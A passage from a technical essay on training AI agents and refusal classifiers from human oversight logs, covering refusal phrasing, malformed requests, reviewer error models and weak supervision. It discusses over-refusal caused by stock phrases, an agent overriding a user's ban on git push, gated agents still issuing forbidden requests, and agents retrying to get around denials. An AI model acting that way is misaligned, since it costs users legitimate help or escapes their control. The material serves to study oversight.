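Adding a reason to the stock phrase didn't make the model answer more harmless requests. It answered more only when the phrase was removed, and more still when the reason named what the user had asked for. Safety stayed roughly the same, although the model trained on reasons alone answered 6% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 2% for the model trained on both the phrase and the reason. In separate jailbreak tests, the two models performed almost equally.

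The stock refusal phrase seems to do harm partly because it is always the same. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason instead, the model answered only 45% of the harmless requests, even though those words don't refuse anything. With fifteen different ways of declining, it answered 55%. The researchers also blanked out words in harmless requests to see which ones affected how the reply began. In the model trained with stock phrases, the opening usually depended on an isolated risky word such as "kill", while in the reason-only model it nearly always depended on a meaningful part of the request.

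In another test, which comes close to imitating a written rule, the researchers added the stock phrase only where a harmful request contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" requests, down from 88%, while most other requests were unaffected. Requests about money were an exception, and the model answered fewer of them whichever word the researchers chose. The pattern in the training data had become a partial ban on a word, much as Yu's refusals became a ban on calendar events.

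Giving reasons also helped in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and with up to 2,048 safety examples. It still helped when the researchers shortened each reason to one sentence, about the length of the stock phrase, so longer replies don't explain the benefit.

These models were writing replies, not choosing actions, so applying the result to oversight logs is an inference. The label "refused" is like a stock phrase because it is identical for every request. If the parallel holds, storing a reason next to that label would change little as long as the model still trained mainly on the label. A rule's name might help less than a reason that mentions the request, such as "the user never named this recipient". A gate like Yu's could generate such reasons automatically, because each refusal includes the rule and the condition that matched.

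### The developers' arguments for judgment

AI developers have made a broader case for explaining rules to models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. According to the document, clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to identify and are harder for manipulators to argue away. They work best where errors have severe consequences or individual judgment is unreliable. But the people who write rules can't anticipate every situation, and following a rule where it doesn't serve its purpose leads to bad results.

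Askell and colleagues also argue that rules without explanations generalize worse than good judgment combined with a few well-understood rules. Their example is a model that must always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions. It might learn that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to, and then apply that lesson elsewhere. They therefore try to explain even the few absolute prohibitions they keep. Anthropic announced the document in *Claude's new constitution*, which contrasts this approach with the company's previous constitution, a list of separate principles.

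In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI makes a related argument about its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The company says models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is testing new training methods to teach these values, and that it admits its models don't yet fully reflect them.

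These are statements of belief and intention, and the constitution includes no measurements to support its claim about unexplained rules. Yu's results on this are mixed. Unexplained refusals generalized badly when the agent gave up calendar events, but fairly well when an agent trained on banking and travel also broke fewer workspace rules. Yu didn't give explanations to any group of agents, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have prevented the loss.

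Judgment also has risks. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage of the new Model Spec that warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. Suppose a user has forbidden `git push` because each push starts an expensive deployment. An agent that has learned the reason might be more careful with other commands that start a deployment, even though no rule covers them. It might also decide that a small correction is worth pushing, despite the user's prohibition. Keeping the rule in the gate prevents that push whatever the agent has learned. Yu also recommends keeping the gate for the trained agent. With the gate switched on, that agent still made a forbidden request in 8.8% of runs, compared with 39.2% before training.

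## What should be done with malformed requests?

A rule refusal at least records that somebody wanted to stop a kind of action. When a request fails because of a misnamed field or a broken connection, nobody has decided anything about the action, so the record shouldn't count as a human objection. If the agent made the mistake, a developer can still use the record to teach it to write valid requests, but if the software failed, training the agent on the record would penalize it for something it didn't do.

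### Who was at fault?

| Case | Example | Usual fault |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid arguments | `npm test` in a field called `cmd` instead of `command` | Agent |
| Missing tool | A call to a tool that isn't there | Agent if it invented the tool, software if someone forgot to install it |
| Timeout that counts as "no" | The reviewer sends no verdict in time | Software or nobody |
| Failed permission prompt | The connection closes before the prompt appears | Software |
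| Request too vague to judge | "Delete the old files", with no files named | Agent if it could have asked, otherwise the user |

*CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle tool errors, similarly distinguishes model errors, such as wrong parameter names, from failures of the environment. A missing tool can fall into either category. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) includes rules for labeling failed agent runs and gives the example of a task that requires reading figures when no image-reading software is installed. Under these rules, the environment is at fault only if the agent had no reasonable workaround.

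Whether anyone is at fault for a timeout depends on what ran out of time. If a person is away when Aegis's five-minute limit expires, neither the person nor the agent has done anything wrong. But if an approved command never finishes because the agent wrote an endless loop, the agent is at fault.

Vague requests are hard to spot because the agent may fill in the missing details itself. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes an earlier finding that models tend to invent plausible values for missing parameters instead of asking the user. The training method in *IACM-RL* (2026) discourages this by deducting a full point when the agent calls a tool but should have asked a question, whereas it deducts only 0.3 to 0.5 points for a badly formatted response.

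A log needs "unknown" as a possible cause because some failures remain unexplained. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) examined 746 failed runs on long software tasks and attributed 526 to the agent and 141 to infrastructure crashes, but couldn't confidently classify the other 79.

### Inability and prohibition

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl et al., 2024), published when most research on assistant refusals concerned harmful requests, makes a related distinction. It sorts more than 8,400 refusals from public training data into 16 categories. Some cover things a model should not do, such as revealing private information. Others cover things it cannot do, for example because the instruction makes no sense, the user asks for a bug fix without supplying the code, or the model has no access to the necessary service.

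A model may be both unable and forbidden to produce a violent image, and the same overlap can occur at a gate. If an agent puts `git push origin main` in the wrong field, the format check rejects the request before it reaches the deny rule. The log should therefore store validity and permission separately, and leave permission blank until it has been judged. A developer who can reconstruct the intended command could run the gate's rules on it to fill in part of the permission field.

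Sorting refusals afterwards is unreliable. When four people independently labeled 501 of the assistant refusals, they all agreed on a single category for only 27%. Von Recum and colleagues had chosen varied and unusual examples, but they also note that many replies gave no explicit reason.

US mortgage lenders record a denial, which requires a credit decision, separately from a file closed because it was incomplete. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) collects their data, and its *2026 FIG (Filing Instructions Guide)* assigns code 3 to a denied application, 4 to one the applicant withdrew and 5 to a file closed for incompleteness. According to the CFPB's *§ 1003.4 Compilation of reportable data*, code 5 applies only if the lender sent a written notice asking for the missing information and the applicant didn't respond in time.

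The separation isn't complete. If the lender then sends a formal rejection because of the missing information, it may report either code 3 or code 5. Incomplete requests for preapproval don't appear in the data. So even with a separate code for incomplete files, the share of denials depends partly on how lenders use these options.

### When dropping the record works

Dropping malformed requests is usually right when the software failed and the developer is training the agent. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents by comparing a group of runs at the same task. A run's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat the choices it made in runs with positive advantages.

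Suppose three of four runs succeed, with a reward of 1, and a server crash ends the fourth. If the crash counts as a failure, the successes get an advantage of +0.58 and the crashed run gets −1.73, so the agent learns to avoid whatever it did before the crash. If the developer drops the crashed run before calculating the advantages, the other three have equal rewards and each gets an advantage of zero. Dropping it afterward would leave the successes with an undeserved +0.58.

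Pu and colleagues drop such runs before scoring, but count a timeout as a failure if the agent caused it. Similar training had stalled at a score of about 47 before they stabilized the servers and added this handling, and reached 73–74 afterwards. They can't separate the effect of dropping runs from the effect of losing fewer runs, and they didn't record how many they dropped. Their system also has to guess whether the agent or the server caused a fault. If it wrongly attributes a crash the agent caused to the server, dropping the run makes the agent look better than it is.

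Such faults can be common. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit that found at least one sandbox-caused failure in about 16% of early training runs. The developers had first blamed the learning algorithm. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), researchers made tools fail at random while training a small model. The model tolerated failure rates of up to 5%, but learned more slowly and less steadily at 10%.

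### Why dropping isn't neutral

The agent's own mistakes are not a random sample of its requests. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents for tool calls based on false assumptions about the environment, a broader category than malformed requests. Such calls appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. The difference also held among tasks that had both failed and successful runs, so task difficulty can't fully explain it.

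*AgentEscapeBench* (2026) tested agents on puzzles with unfamiliar tools. At the highest difficulty, MiniMax-M2 left out a required parameter 13.4 times per puzzle on average. Harder puzzles probably involve more calls, so errors per call may rise less steeply than errors per puzzle. GPT-5 often used the wrong call format for these tools, while other models almost never did. Newer models may make fewer such errors, since *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) found that the main difficulty had shifted from syntax to meaning.

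Imagine 100 requests to a rarely used tool. The agent never corrects the malformed ones, and people judge the rest:

| Request | Sent | Malformed | Judged by people | Refused by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 10 | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Long | 50 | 40 | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 5 (10%) |

With a pooled label, the refusal rate is 55%. Dropping the malformed requests lowers it to 10%, which is much closer to human judgment but still too low. If people had judged all 100 requests at the same rates, they would have refused 17.5%. (This is a case of selective labels, which exist only for requests that an earlier check let through.)

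A classifier that accounts for length could learn the 30% rate for long requests, but only from ten judgments, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The 10% figure would also become outdated once a better agent started writing long requests correctly.

### A separate validity output

Instead of dropping malformed requests, a developer can train a classifier with two outputs. Let *v*(*x*) be the probability that a request is valid, and *h*(*x*) the probability that a person would refuse it if it were. In a gate with only a format check and a person, the probability that a request is stopped is

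P(*R* | *x*) = [1 − *v*(*x*)] + *v*(*x*) × *h*(*x*)

For the rare tool, this is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55. This equals the pooled rate, but the developer can now see that human judgments account for only five of the 55 percentage points.

A malformed request adds −log(1 − *v*(*x*)) to the training loss. A valid one adds −log *v*(*x*) plus the usual cross-entropy loss for *h*(*x*). *h*(*x*) therefore learns from the same human judgments as it would if malformed requests were dropped, and the shortage of long requests remains. But developers can take a low *v*(*x*) as a sign that there are few human judgments about that kind of request. It may also indicate that a tool has a confusing description. Failures caused by server outages should be excluded when training *v*(*x*), or it will partly predict when the servers fail.

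### Masking invalid actions

Software can also prevent the agent from choosing an invalid action, a technique called invalid action masking. Developers of game-playing systems were already using it when *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explained why it works.

Suppose an agent gives four actions equal scores, so each has a probability of 25%. If the third is invalid, the software masks it by replacing its score with a huge negative number, and the probability of each of the other three rises to 33%. The agent then chooses the first action and earns a reward of 1. Without the mask, training would push the first score up by 0.75 and each of the others down by 0.25. With the mask, the changes are +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The invalid action's score doesn't change, so the agent learns nothing about that action.

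Huang and Ontañón compared masking with penalties in a simple strategy game where the agent earns points for gathering resources. Larger maps offer far more invalid choices. These are average scores over four training runs, where 40 counts as solving the task:

| Treatment | 4×4 map | 10×10 map | 16×16 map | 24×24 map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Penalty of 0.01 per invalid action | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
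| Penalty of 1 per invalid action | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mask removed after training | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, the agent with the large penalty stopped choosing invalid units but also gathered nothing, much like Yu's airline agent that stopped making changes. The last row shows a weakness of masking. When the mask was removed, the agent chose invalid actions again because it had never learned to avoid them.

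For tool calls, the closest equivalent is constrained decoding, in which software keeps the model from generating text that would break the required format. This can prevent a misnamed field, but not a flight date in the past or a timeout.

### Rewarding format separately

Penalties have worked better for language models than in that game, perhaps because the models can write some valid calls from the start. A common design, from *ToolRL* (2025), gives a reward of 0 or 1 for format and between −3 and 3 for choosing the right tools and parameters.

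Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, used these two rewards to train a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The usual method adds the rewards before calculating the advantage. If there are two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, totals of 0 and 1 then produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, so meeting both goals counts no more than meeting one. GDPO scales each reward separately before adding them. The results are averages over five training runs:

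| Training | Correct format | Tool-calling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| Rewards added first | 76.3% | 30.2% |
| Rewards added first, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0% | 29.3% |
| Rewards scaled separately | 80.7% | 32.8% |

The model in the third row never produced the required layout, yet it chose and filled in tools almost as accurately as the model in the second row, so poor formatting doesn't necessarily mean poor task skill. The layout covers the whole reply, including the reasoning, so the benchmark could presumably still read the calls. A gate that required the layout would refuse all of this model's requests.

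Other experiments have had mixed results on whether format should earn credit by itself. In *MCP Bridge* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model rewarded only for format reached an F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken tool choices, of 73.4%. Rewarding only the choice of tool gave 68.6%, and rewarding both matched the format-only score. But *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) found that giving 0.2 points for format and 0.2 for the right tool name worked worse than an all-or-nothing reward. The researchers suspect that partial credit led the model to optimize for easy points. The all-or-nothing reward still required the correct format, so both results are compatible with making format a condition for success.

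*ToolRLA* (2026) comes closest to what an oversight log needs. It gives partial credit when parameters are malformed, gives no correctness credit for the wrong tool, and deducts ten points for breaking a compliance rule. Calls to invented tools fell from about 8% to under 1%, but the developers also listed the tools in the prompt, checked tool names and trained the model on examples of recovering from errors.

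The format check must also distinguish an agent's mistakes from failures it didn't cause. *Agent World Model* (2026) has a format rule requiring every call to receive a response without an error. Applied literally, that rule would penalize an agent for a server outage.

### When a broken call is corrected and approved

Suppose the agent sends `npm test` in the field `cmd`, the format check refuses it, and the agent sends it again in `command`. A person then approves it. The pooled log now contains a refusal and an approval of the same command. If the classifier's input includes the command but not the field name, its best estimate is a 50% chance of refusal, although the only person who saw the command approved it. If the agent makes the same mistake nine times before correcting it, the estimate rises to 90%.

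Linking malformed requests to their corrected versions lets the developer keep the person's approval as the only judgment of the action and use the failed attempts as examples of format errors. It also narrows the gap left by dropping malformed requests, since a person reviews the corrected ones. But the developer shouldn't apply the person's verdict to an earlier attempt if the correction changed the action. If an agent calls a deletion tool without naming a folder and then adds `results/`, a refusal of the second request doesn't show whether the person would have refused to delete a different folder.

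Agents correct some mistakes more often than others. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that agents often recovered quickly after choosing the wrong tool, but after supplying wrong parameters they tended to trust the result and carry on. Linked retries will therefore contain more of the errors that agents notice easily.

The reason for the first refusal also affects how to interpret a retry. After a real denial, OpenAI's Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. A timeout involves no verdict on the action, so asking again may be reasonable. If the log records both as denials, a developer could train the agent not to retry after a timeout, or mistake an attempt to get around a denial for a harmless retry.

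Mortgage data has the same problem with repeated attempts. If an applicant asks a lender to reconsider a denied or incomplete application within the same calendar year, the CFPB lets the lender either keep the original identifier or report a new application. One lender may therefore report one application where another reports two. The retry link proposed earlier would avoid this ambiguity in an agent's log.

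## Can models of individual reviewers separate judgment from error?

After a developer sets aside malformed requests, the remaining human decisions still include both considered judgments and slips. One user might refuse a command because it would delete the only copy of a file, while another means to approve a harmless test but clicks "No". Statistical models can estimate how often each person makes mistakes, even when nobody knows the right answers. But they generally need several people to judge the same requests, and in an ordinary oversight log each request has only one reviewer.

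### The Dawid-Skene model

The basic method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records when the true answers weren't available.

Applied to permission requests, their model gives every action a hidden true label, "dangerous" or "safe". Each reviewer has an error table, which needs only two numbers for yes-or-no decisions. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer refuses, and the false-refusal rate is the share of safe actions that the reviewer refuses. The model assumes that each reviewer's rates are the same for every request and that reviewers err independently, so one reviewer's mistake on a dangerous action doesn't make another's more likely.

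Suppose 5% of requests are dangerous. Reviewer A catches 60% of them and wrongly refuses 2% of safe requests. Reviewer B catches 13.6%, like the average tester in Anthropic's planted-command study, and wrongly refuses 3%. If A refuses a request and B approves it, Bayes' rule gives

P(dangerous) = (0.05 × 0.60 × 0.864) / (0.05 × 0.60 × 0.864 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.97) ≈ 0.58

Here 0.864 is the chance that B misses a dangerous action, and 0.97 is the chance that B approves a safe one. A's refusal alone would have given 61%, so B's approval is hardly reassuring. The same calculation covers the other combinations:

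| Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Chance that the action is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | 88% |
| Refuses | Approves | 58% |
| Approves | Refuses | 9% |
| Approves | Approves | 2% |

A majority vote would treat both middle rows as ties. So would any method that considered the two reviewers equally reliable.

*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) also describes a simpler version with one error rate per reviewer, regardless of the true answer. That version would suit permission prompts poorly. Most requests are safe and B approves nearly everything, so B is wrong about only 7% of all requests but misses 86% of the dangerous ones.

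In practice, the developer doesn't know the error rates. The model estimates them by alternating between two steps, usually starting from the share of reviewers who refused each request:

1. Using the current error tables, calculate the probability *q*ᵢ that each request *i* is dangerous, as in the example.
2. Using those probabilities, recalculate the error tables and the overall share of dangerous requests.

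In the second step, a request with a 58% chance of being dangerous counts as 0.58 of a dangerous request and 0.42 of a safe one. If *y*ᵢⱼ is 1 when reviewer *j* refused request *i* and 0 otherwise, the new rates are

catch rate of *j* = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ*y*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *q*ᵢ

false-refusal rate of *j* = Σᵢ (1 − *q*ᵢ)*y*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ (1 − *q*ᵢ)

The sums run over the requests that *j* reviewed. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing noticeably. This procedure, called expectation-maximization (EM), can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so developers often run it from several starting points.

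This method needs at least three reviewers. Two reviewers' answers can combine in four ways, which gives three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns (two rates for each reviewer and the share of dangerous requests). With three reviewers, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

The hidden label also has no built-in meaning. The model divides the requests in whatever way best explains the reviewers' answers, and the developer then calls one group "dangerous". If reviewers mostly refuse actions outside the task, that group will actually contain out-of-scope actions, and a reviewer who refuses only harmful ones will seem to have a poor catch rate.

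### From error tables to a model of each reviewer

*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) added a classifier to this model. The classifier estimates each case's starting probability from its features, instead of using 5% for every case, and it is trained together with the error tables. On 75 breast lesions assessed by four radiologists, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.879, compared with 0.828 when trained on majority votes and 0.909 when trained on biopsy results. The method therefore closed more than half of the gap between majority-vote and biopsy training, though on a small sample.

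Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the model's main assumptions is entirely true. Some radiologists are better at spotting certain kinds of lesion, so their error rates aren't constant. Nearly all radiologists recognize an advanced cancer, so their answers aren't independent either. Later models relax some of these assumptions. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024), for example, allows for differences between items as well as between raters.

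Neural networks can also predict what each person would answer. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained on photographs of the eye that 31 doctors had graded for damage from diabetes. The network has shared layers that process the image and a separate output for each doctor. Each output is trained only on the photographs that doctor graded. In a second stage, the network learns how much weight to give each doctor's predicted grade. With these weights, it made fewer errors than a network trained on the doctors' average opinion.

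Two doctors gave the same grade 55% of the time, but a doctor who graded the same image twice gave the same grade only 71% of the time. Much of the disagreement between doctors therefore probably came from each doctor's own inconsistency. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) describes the equivalent design for text, with shared language-model layers and a separate layer for each annotator.

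Predicting each person's judgment also lets a developer choose whose opinions should count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer specify a jury, for example six women and six men, and predicts how it would vote on a new case. Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries for judging toxic comments, and these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model's average error in predicting individual jurors' judgments was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

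The 14% measures how much the choice of jury matters, not how much the decisions improved. For an agent's gate, a developer could give database engineers most of the jury seats when a command alters a database. Others could criticize that choice, whereas a pooled dataset gives the most weight to whoever answered the most prompts.

### Disagreement as error or as difference

Researchers still differ on how these models should treat disagreement between reviewers. Treating it as error makes sense when a question has one correct answer, such as whether a pathology slide shows heart tissue. In *BayesPath* (2026), an AI model reads each slide from several views, and an adapted Dawid-Skene model recovered the main misreadings, such as heart read as muscle, without the true labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the original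 Dawid-Skene model to combine two language models' classifications of code comments. Because two annotators alone give too little information, the researchers set the starting error tables from 400 human labels.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* for the opposite approach when people judge which of two AI responses is better. They want datasets to preserve legitimate differences as an end in itself ("Selbstzweck" in German). They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which people disagreed on over 30% of the examples and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely annotation errors.

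Annotators differ in stable ways, but these differences are hard to detect from a single answer. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which of four annotators had produced a label and its written explanation. They were right 57% of the time from one annotation (guessing would give 25%) and 96% of the time from the average of 50 annotations. A permission log would probably need many more decisions per person, because a "yes" or "no" shows far less of someone's style than an explanation does.

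Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to combine the two views. In their basic model, annotator *i*'s answer about item *j* on occasion *t* is

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the true answer, βⱼ is error due to the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the annotator's stable tendency, and σᵢⱼₜ covers passing influences such as fatigue or distraction. A second version of the model lets the true answer differ from person to person. Chew and colleagues also provide a test for which version better fits a task.

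An oversight log would need both versions. A reviewer who approves a command without noticing that it will erase a production database has made a mistake, because the command's effect doesn't depend on who reviews it. But whether an agent may email a client without showing the draft first depends on the user. The gate still has to return one answer. Xu and colleagues discuss a similar constraint in courts, which issue a single ruling but record the dissenting opinions. A log could likewise keep each person's decision beside the final one.

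### Predicting a user's data permissions

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested whether a model can learn one person's permission decisions. They asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding what data it could share in scenarios about travel, finance and six other areas. For each kind of data, participants chose to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it.

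The researchers kept only the "always" and "never" answers, which left 7,563 decisions from 181 people. They divided the questions into five parts and predicted the answers in each part from the other four. The first model was a language model that took as input the person's earlier decisions and details such as age and attitude to privacy. The second used collaborative filtering, a common technique in recommendation systems, to find people with similar decisions. The third combined the two.

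| Information used | Share of decisions predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details only | 100% | 66.9% |
| Personal details and own history | 100% | 84.4% |
| Similar users | 100% | 83.3% |
| Both combined | 100% | 85.1% |
| Both combined, confident predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |

The accuracy without any history is worse than it looks, because participants allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, and a program that always answered "allow" would have been right 69.3% of the time. A history of one to four scenarios raised the model's accuracy to 77.7%. Combining the two kinds of information improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over using a person's own history alone.

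The combined model would also have shared data in 15% of the cases where the user had said never to. Limiting it to confident predictions makes it more accurate but leaves about three quarters of the decisions to the user.

Leaving out the one-time answers probably made the task easier. On average, participants chose "always" for 34% of requests and "never" for 11%, so more than half of the answers applied only to that request. These one-time answers are the most like answers to an ordinary permission prompt, where people decide about one action and may decide differently next time.

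The model's average accuracy was 70% for the fifth of users it predicted worst and 98% for the fifth it predicted best. It predicted one person's decisions correctly only 49% of the time. This person generally shared data about travel, health and the smart home but tended to withhold it in finance, shopping and social settings. That looks like a sensible preference, but the model often applied the pattern from one group of topics to the other. A developer who took low predictability as a sign of carelessness would discard this person's decisions, even though they drew clear distinctions between topics.

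High accuracy doesn't show that the decisions were good, either, because a model that predicts people perfectly would repeat their mistakes. For example, when participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared it 78% of the time.

### One reviewer per request

An oversight log is a poor fit for the Dawid-Skene model because reviewers rarely judge the same request. When each request has only one decision, the majority vote is that decision, so every reviewer agrees with the initial "truth" every time. The first error tables therefore give every reviewer a 100% catch rate and a false-refusal rate of zero, and further rounds don't change them.

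Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, estimate each person's reliability even when each item has only one label. They train a classifier on everyone's labels and then compare each person's labels with the classifier's predictions. Someone who answers at random will disagree with the classifier more often than someone who is careful. The resulting reliability estimates determine how much each label counts when they retrain the classifier. In experiments with simulated workers, this method recovered the workers' reliability from a single label per image.

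But the method assumes that workers receive items at random, whereas users of coding agents review requests from their own agents. Suppose one user refuses 10% of requests and another refuses 1%. The first may be stricter, or may be working on a live customer database while the second is building a hobby website. If the request's description doesn't show this difference, the classifier predicts the same refusal rate for both, and the user with the riskier project looks like an unreliable reviewer. A company with a shared approval queue could assign requests at random, but its reviewers would know less about each project.

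Each person also needs to label many items. At the 3% refusal rate Anthropic reports, a user who answers 200 prompts produces only about six refusals from which to estimate their habits.

Declining attention is another problem because the error tables assume constant rates. If the catch rate fell from 17% to 5% over a session, as it did in Anthropic's study, while 5% of requests were dangerous and the false-refusal rate stayed at 3%, the chance that a refused request was dangerous would fall from 23% to 8%. It would stay at 23% if false refusals fell in the same proportion as catches. A developer could estimate separate error tables for early and late prompts, but each would be based on even fewer refusals.

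Reviewers may also share blind spots. The model would count five approvals of the uninformative `python3 setup.py` prompt as strong evidence of safety, even though all five reviewers lacked the same information.

### Why a rule can't be one more annotator

The model fails if a developer enters a deny rule as an additional reviewer with its own error table, because a rule's errors depend on the input and repeat exactly. A separate problem is that the rule and the person never decide the same request in a live log. The developer can fix this second problem by replaying the rule on requests that people on other teams have judged.

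Suppose a rule refuses every command that begins with `git push`, and it refuses 100 requests. Twenty are forced pushes, which overwrite shared history, and 16 of those are dangerous. The other 80 are ordinary pushes, and all of them are safe. An error table would give every refusal by the rule the same 16% chance of being dangerous, although the true figure is 80% for forced pushes and zero for ordinary ones. A classifier that reads the command could learn some of the difference, but the error table would still treat all safe requests as equally likely to be refused by the rule.

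The exact repetition does more damage when two rules overlap. Suppose an employer and a user each write a rule against `git push`, and the developer enters both rules and a person as three reviewers. The two rules always agree. Because the model assumes that reviewers err independently, it can fit their perfect agreement only by setting both rules' error rates to zero. The hidden label then means "is a push" instead of "dangerous". If the person refuses 10% of pushes, the model estimates the person's catch rate at 10% and counts the other 90% of pushes as dangerous actions the person missed.

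As with pooled labels, random errors do much less harm than a rule's errors. When Guan and colleagues replaced half of the labels on images of handwritten digits with random wrong ones, a network's error rate rose only from 1.0% to 2.3%. A rule's errors are more like labeling every 7 as a 1, a mistake the network would have learned to repeat.

An automated reviewer falls somewhere in between. Ten answers from the same model aren't ten independent opinions, because they may all rest on the same misreading of the request. *BayesPath* handles a similar problem by counting all readings of one slide as a single vote. Estimating the accuracy of rules from their agreement requires a method that accounts for their overlap.

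### Planted test cases and double review

Developers could collect some of the missing information by planting test cases whose right answers they already know, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. They could then measure each reviewer's catch rate directly. About a dozen clearly dangerous cases would usually be enough to tell reviewer A from reviewer B, since A would refuse about seven and B one or two. Measuring B's rate more precisely would take more cases, and even 100 would leave a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points.

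Few users would tolerate 100 fake prompts, so a developer would probably have to pool the results across people and estimate how the catch rate changes during a session. The fake prompts would anchor the model, as the 400 human labels did for the code comments. They should include both subtle and obvious dangers, and some safe requests to measure false refusals. Users who know about the tests may read more carefully than usual, or start dismissing real dangers as tests.

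Checking reviewers takes more work when no answer is clearly right. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *How Humans Help LLMs* how many labels an expert must inspect to judge whether a reviewer comparing AI responses is paying attention. For three of four datasets, the expert would need to inspect between 100 and 500 labels, even under favorable assumptions, because so many of the comparisons were close.

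Double review, in which a second person judges the same request independently, creates the overlap that the Dawid-Skene model needs. But most results would be uninformative. If reviewers A and B from the earlier example both judged 1,000 requests, they would both approve about 920, disagree on 75 and both refuse only five. Double-reviewing a larger share of the requests that someone has already refused would be more efficient, provided the developer corrects for the selection. The developer would still need a third reviewer or some planted cases to estimate all the rates.

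Another person's opinion also can't settle every disagreement. A colleague who doesn't know that `results/` holds the only copy of the measurements may well approve deleting it. With enough such cases, the model would classify the user's best-informed refusals as errors. Double review works for dangers that any competent person could recognize from the screen, but not for facts or wishes that only the user knows.

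For those, the developer can ask the same person again. Liu and colleagues recommend showing annotators some items twice and measuring how often their answers match. They assume that an inattentive annotator chooses at random between two equally likely answers, so careless work produces many mismatches. On permission prompts, however, careless people tend to approve. Someone who always clicks "Yes" would match their earlier answers every time, and someone who refuses a random 3% of requests would match them 94% of the time.

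Repeating only the refused requests would be more informative. A person who refuses 3% of requests at random would refuse the same one again 3% of the time, while someone with a settled objection would usually refuse again. The developer should repeat the request before circumstances change and show the original context, because a user who has since backed up the measurements can approve the same deletion without being inconsistent.

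## Can rules and human decisions be combined as weak labels?

Error tables work better for people than for rules. Another way to combine the two is weak supervision, which trains models on many easily obtained but imperfect labels. It estimates how reliable each source is from how often the sources agree. This requires several sources to have judged the same requests, which an ordinary oversight log almost never records.

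### Rules that vote or abstain

In *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016), users write short programs, called labeling functions, instead of labeling examples by hand. Each function takes one item and either labels it or abstains. A deny rule fits this description, since it labels the commands it matches "refuse" and abstains on the rest. A developer can enter a person's decisions the same way, as labels on the requests that person saw.

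The method has three steps:

1. Run every labeling function on every item. The result is a table with a row for each item, a column for each function and many empty cells.
2. Fit a model of the votes. In the simplest version, function *i* votes on any item with probability βᵢ, and its vote is correct with probability αᵢ. The software looks for the values that make the observed votes most likely, without using any true labels.
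3. Calculate the probability *q* that each item's true label is "refuse", and train a classifier on these probabilities.

The classifier's loss is the usual cross-entropy with *q* in place of a definite yes or no.

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a working system. In one project, it looked for sentences reporting that a chemical causes a disease, and one function voted when the word "causes" appeared between the two names. All 33 functions abstained on a sentence about weakness after a dose of magnesium, but the trained neural network classified it correctly. Across several projects, such classifiers performed within 3.6%, on average, of models trained on large hand-labeled datasets. A classifier trained partly on a `git push` rule might similarly learn to recognize `git -C . push`, which the rule misses.

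### Estimating accuracy from agreement

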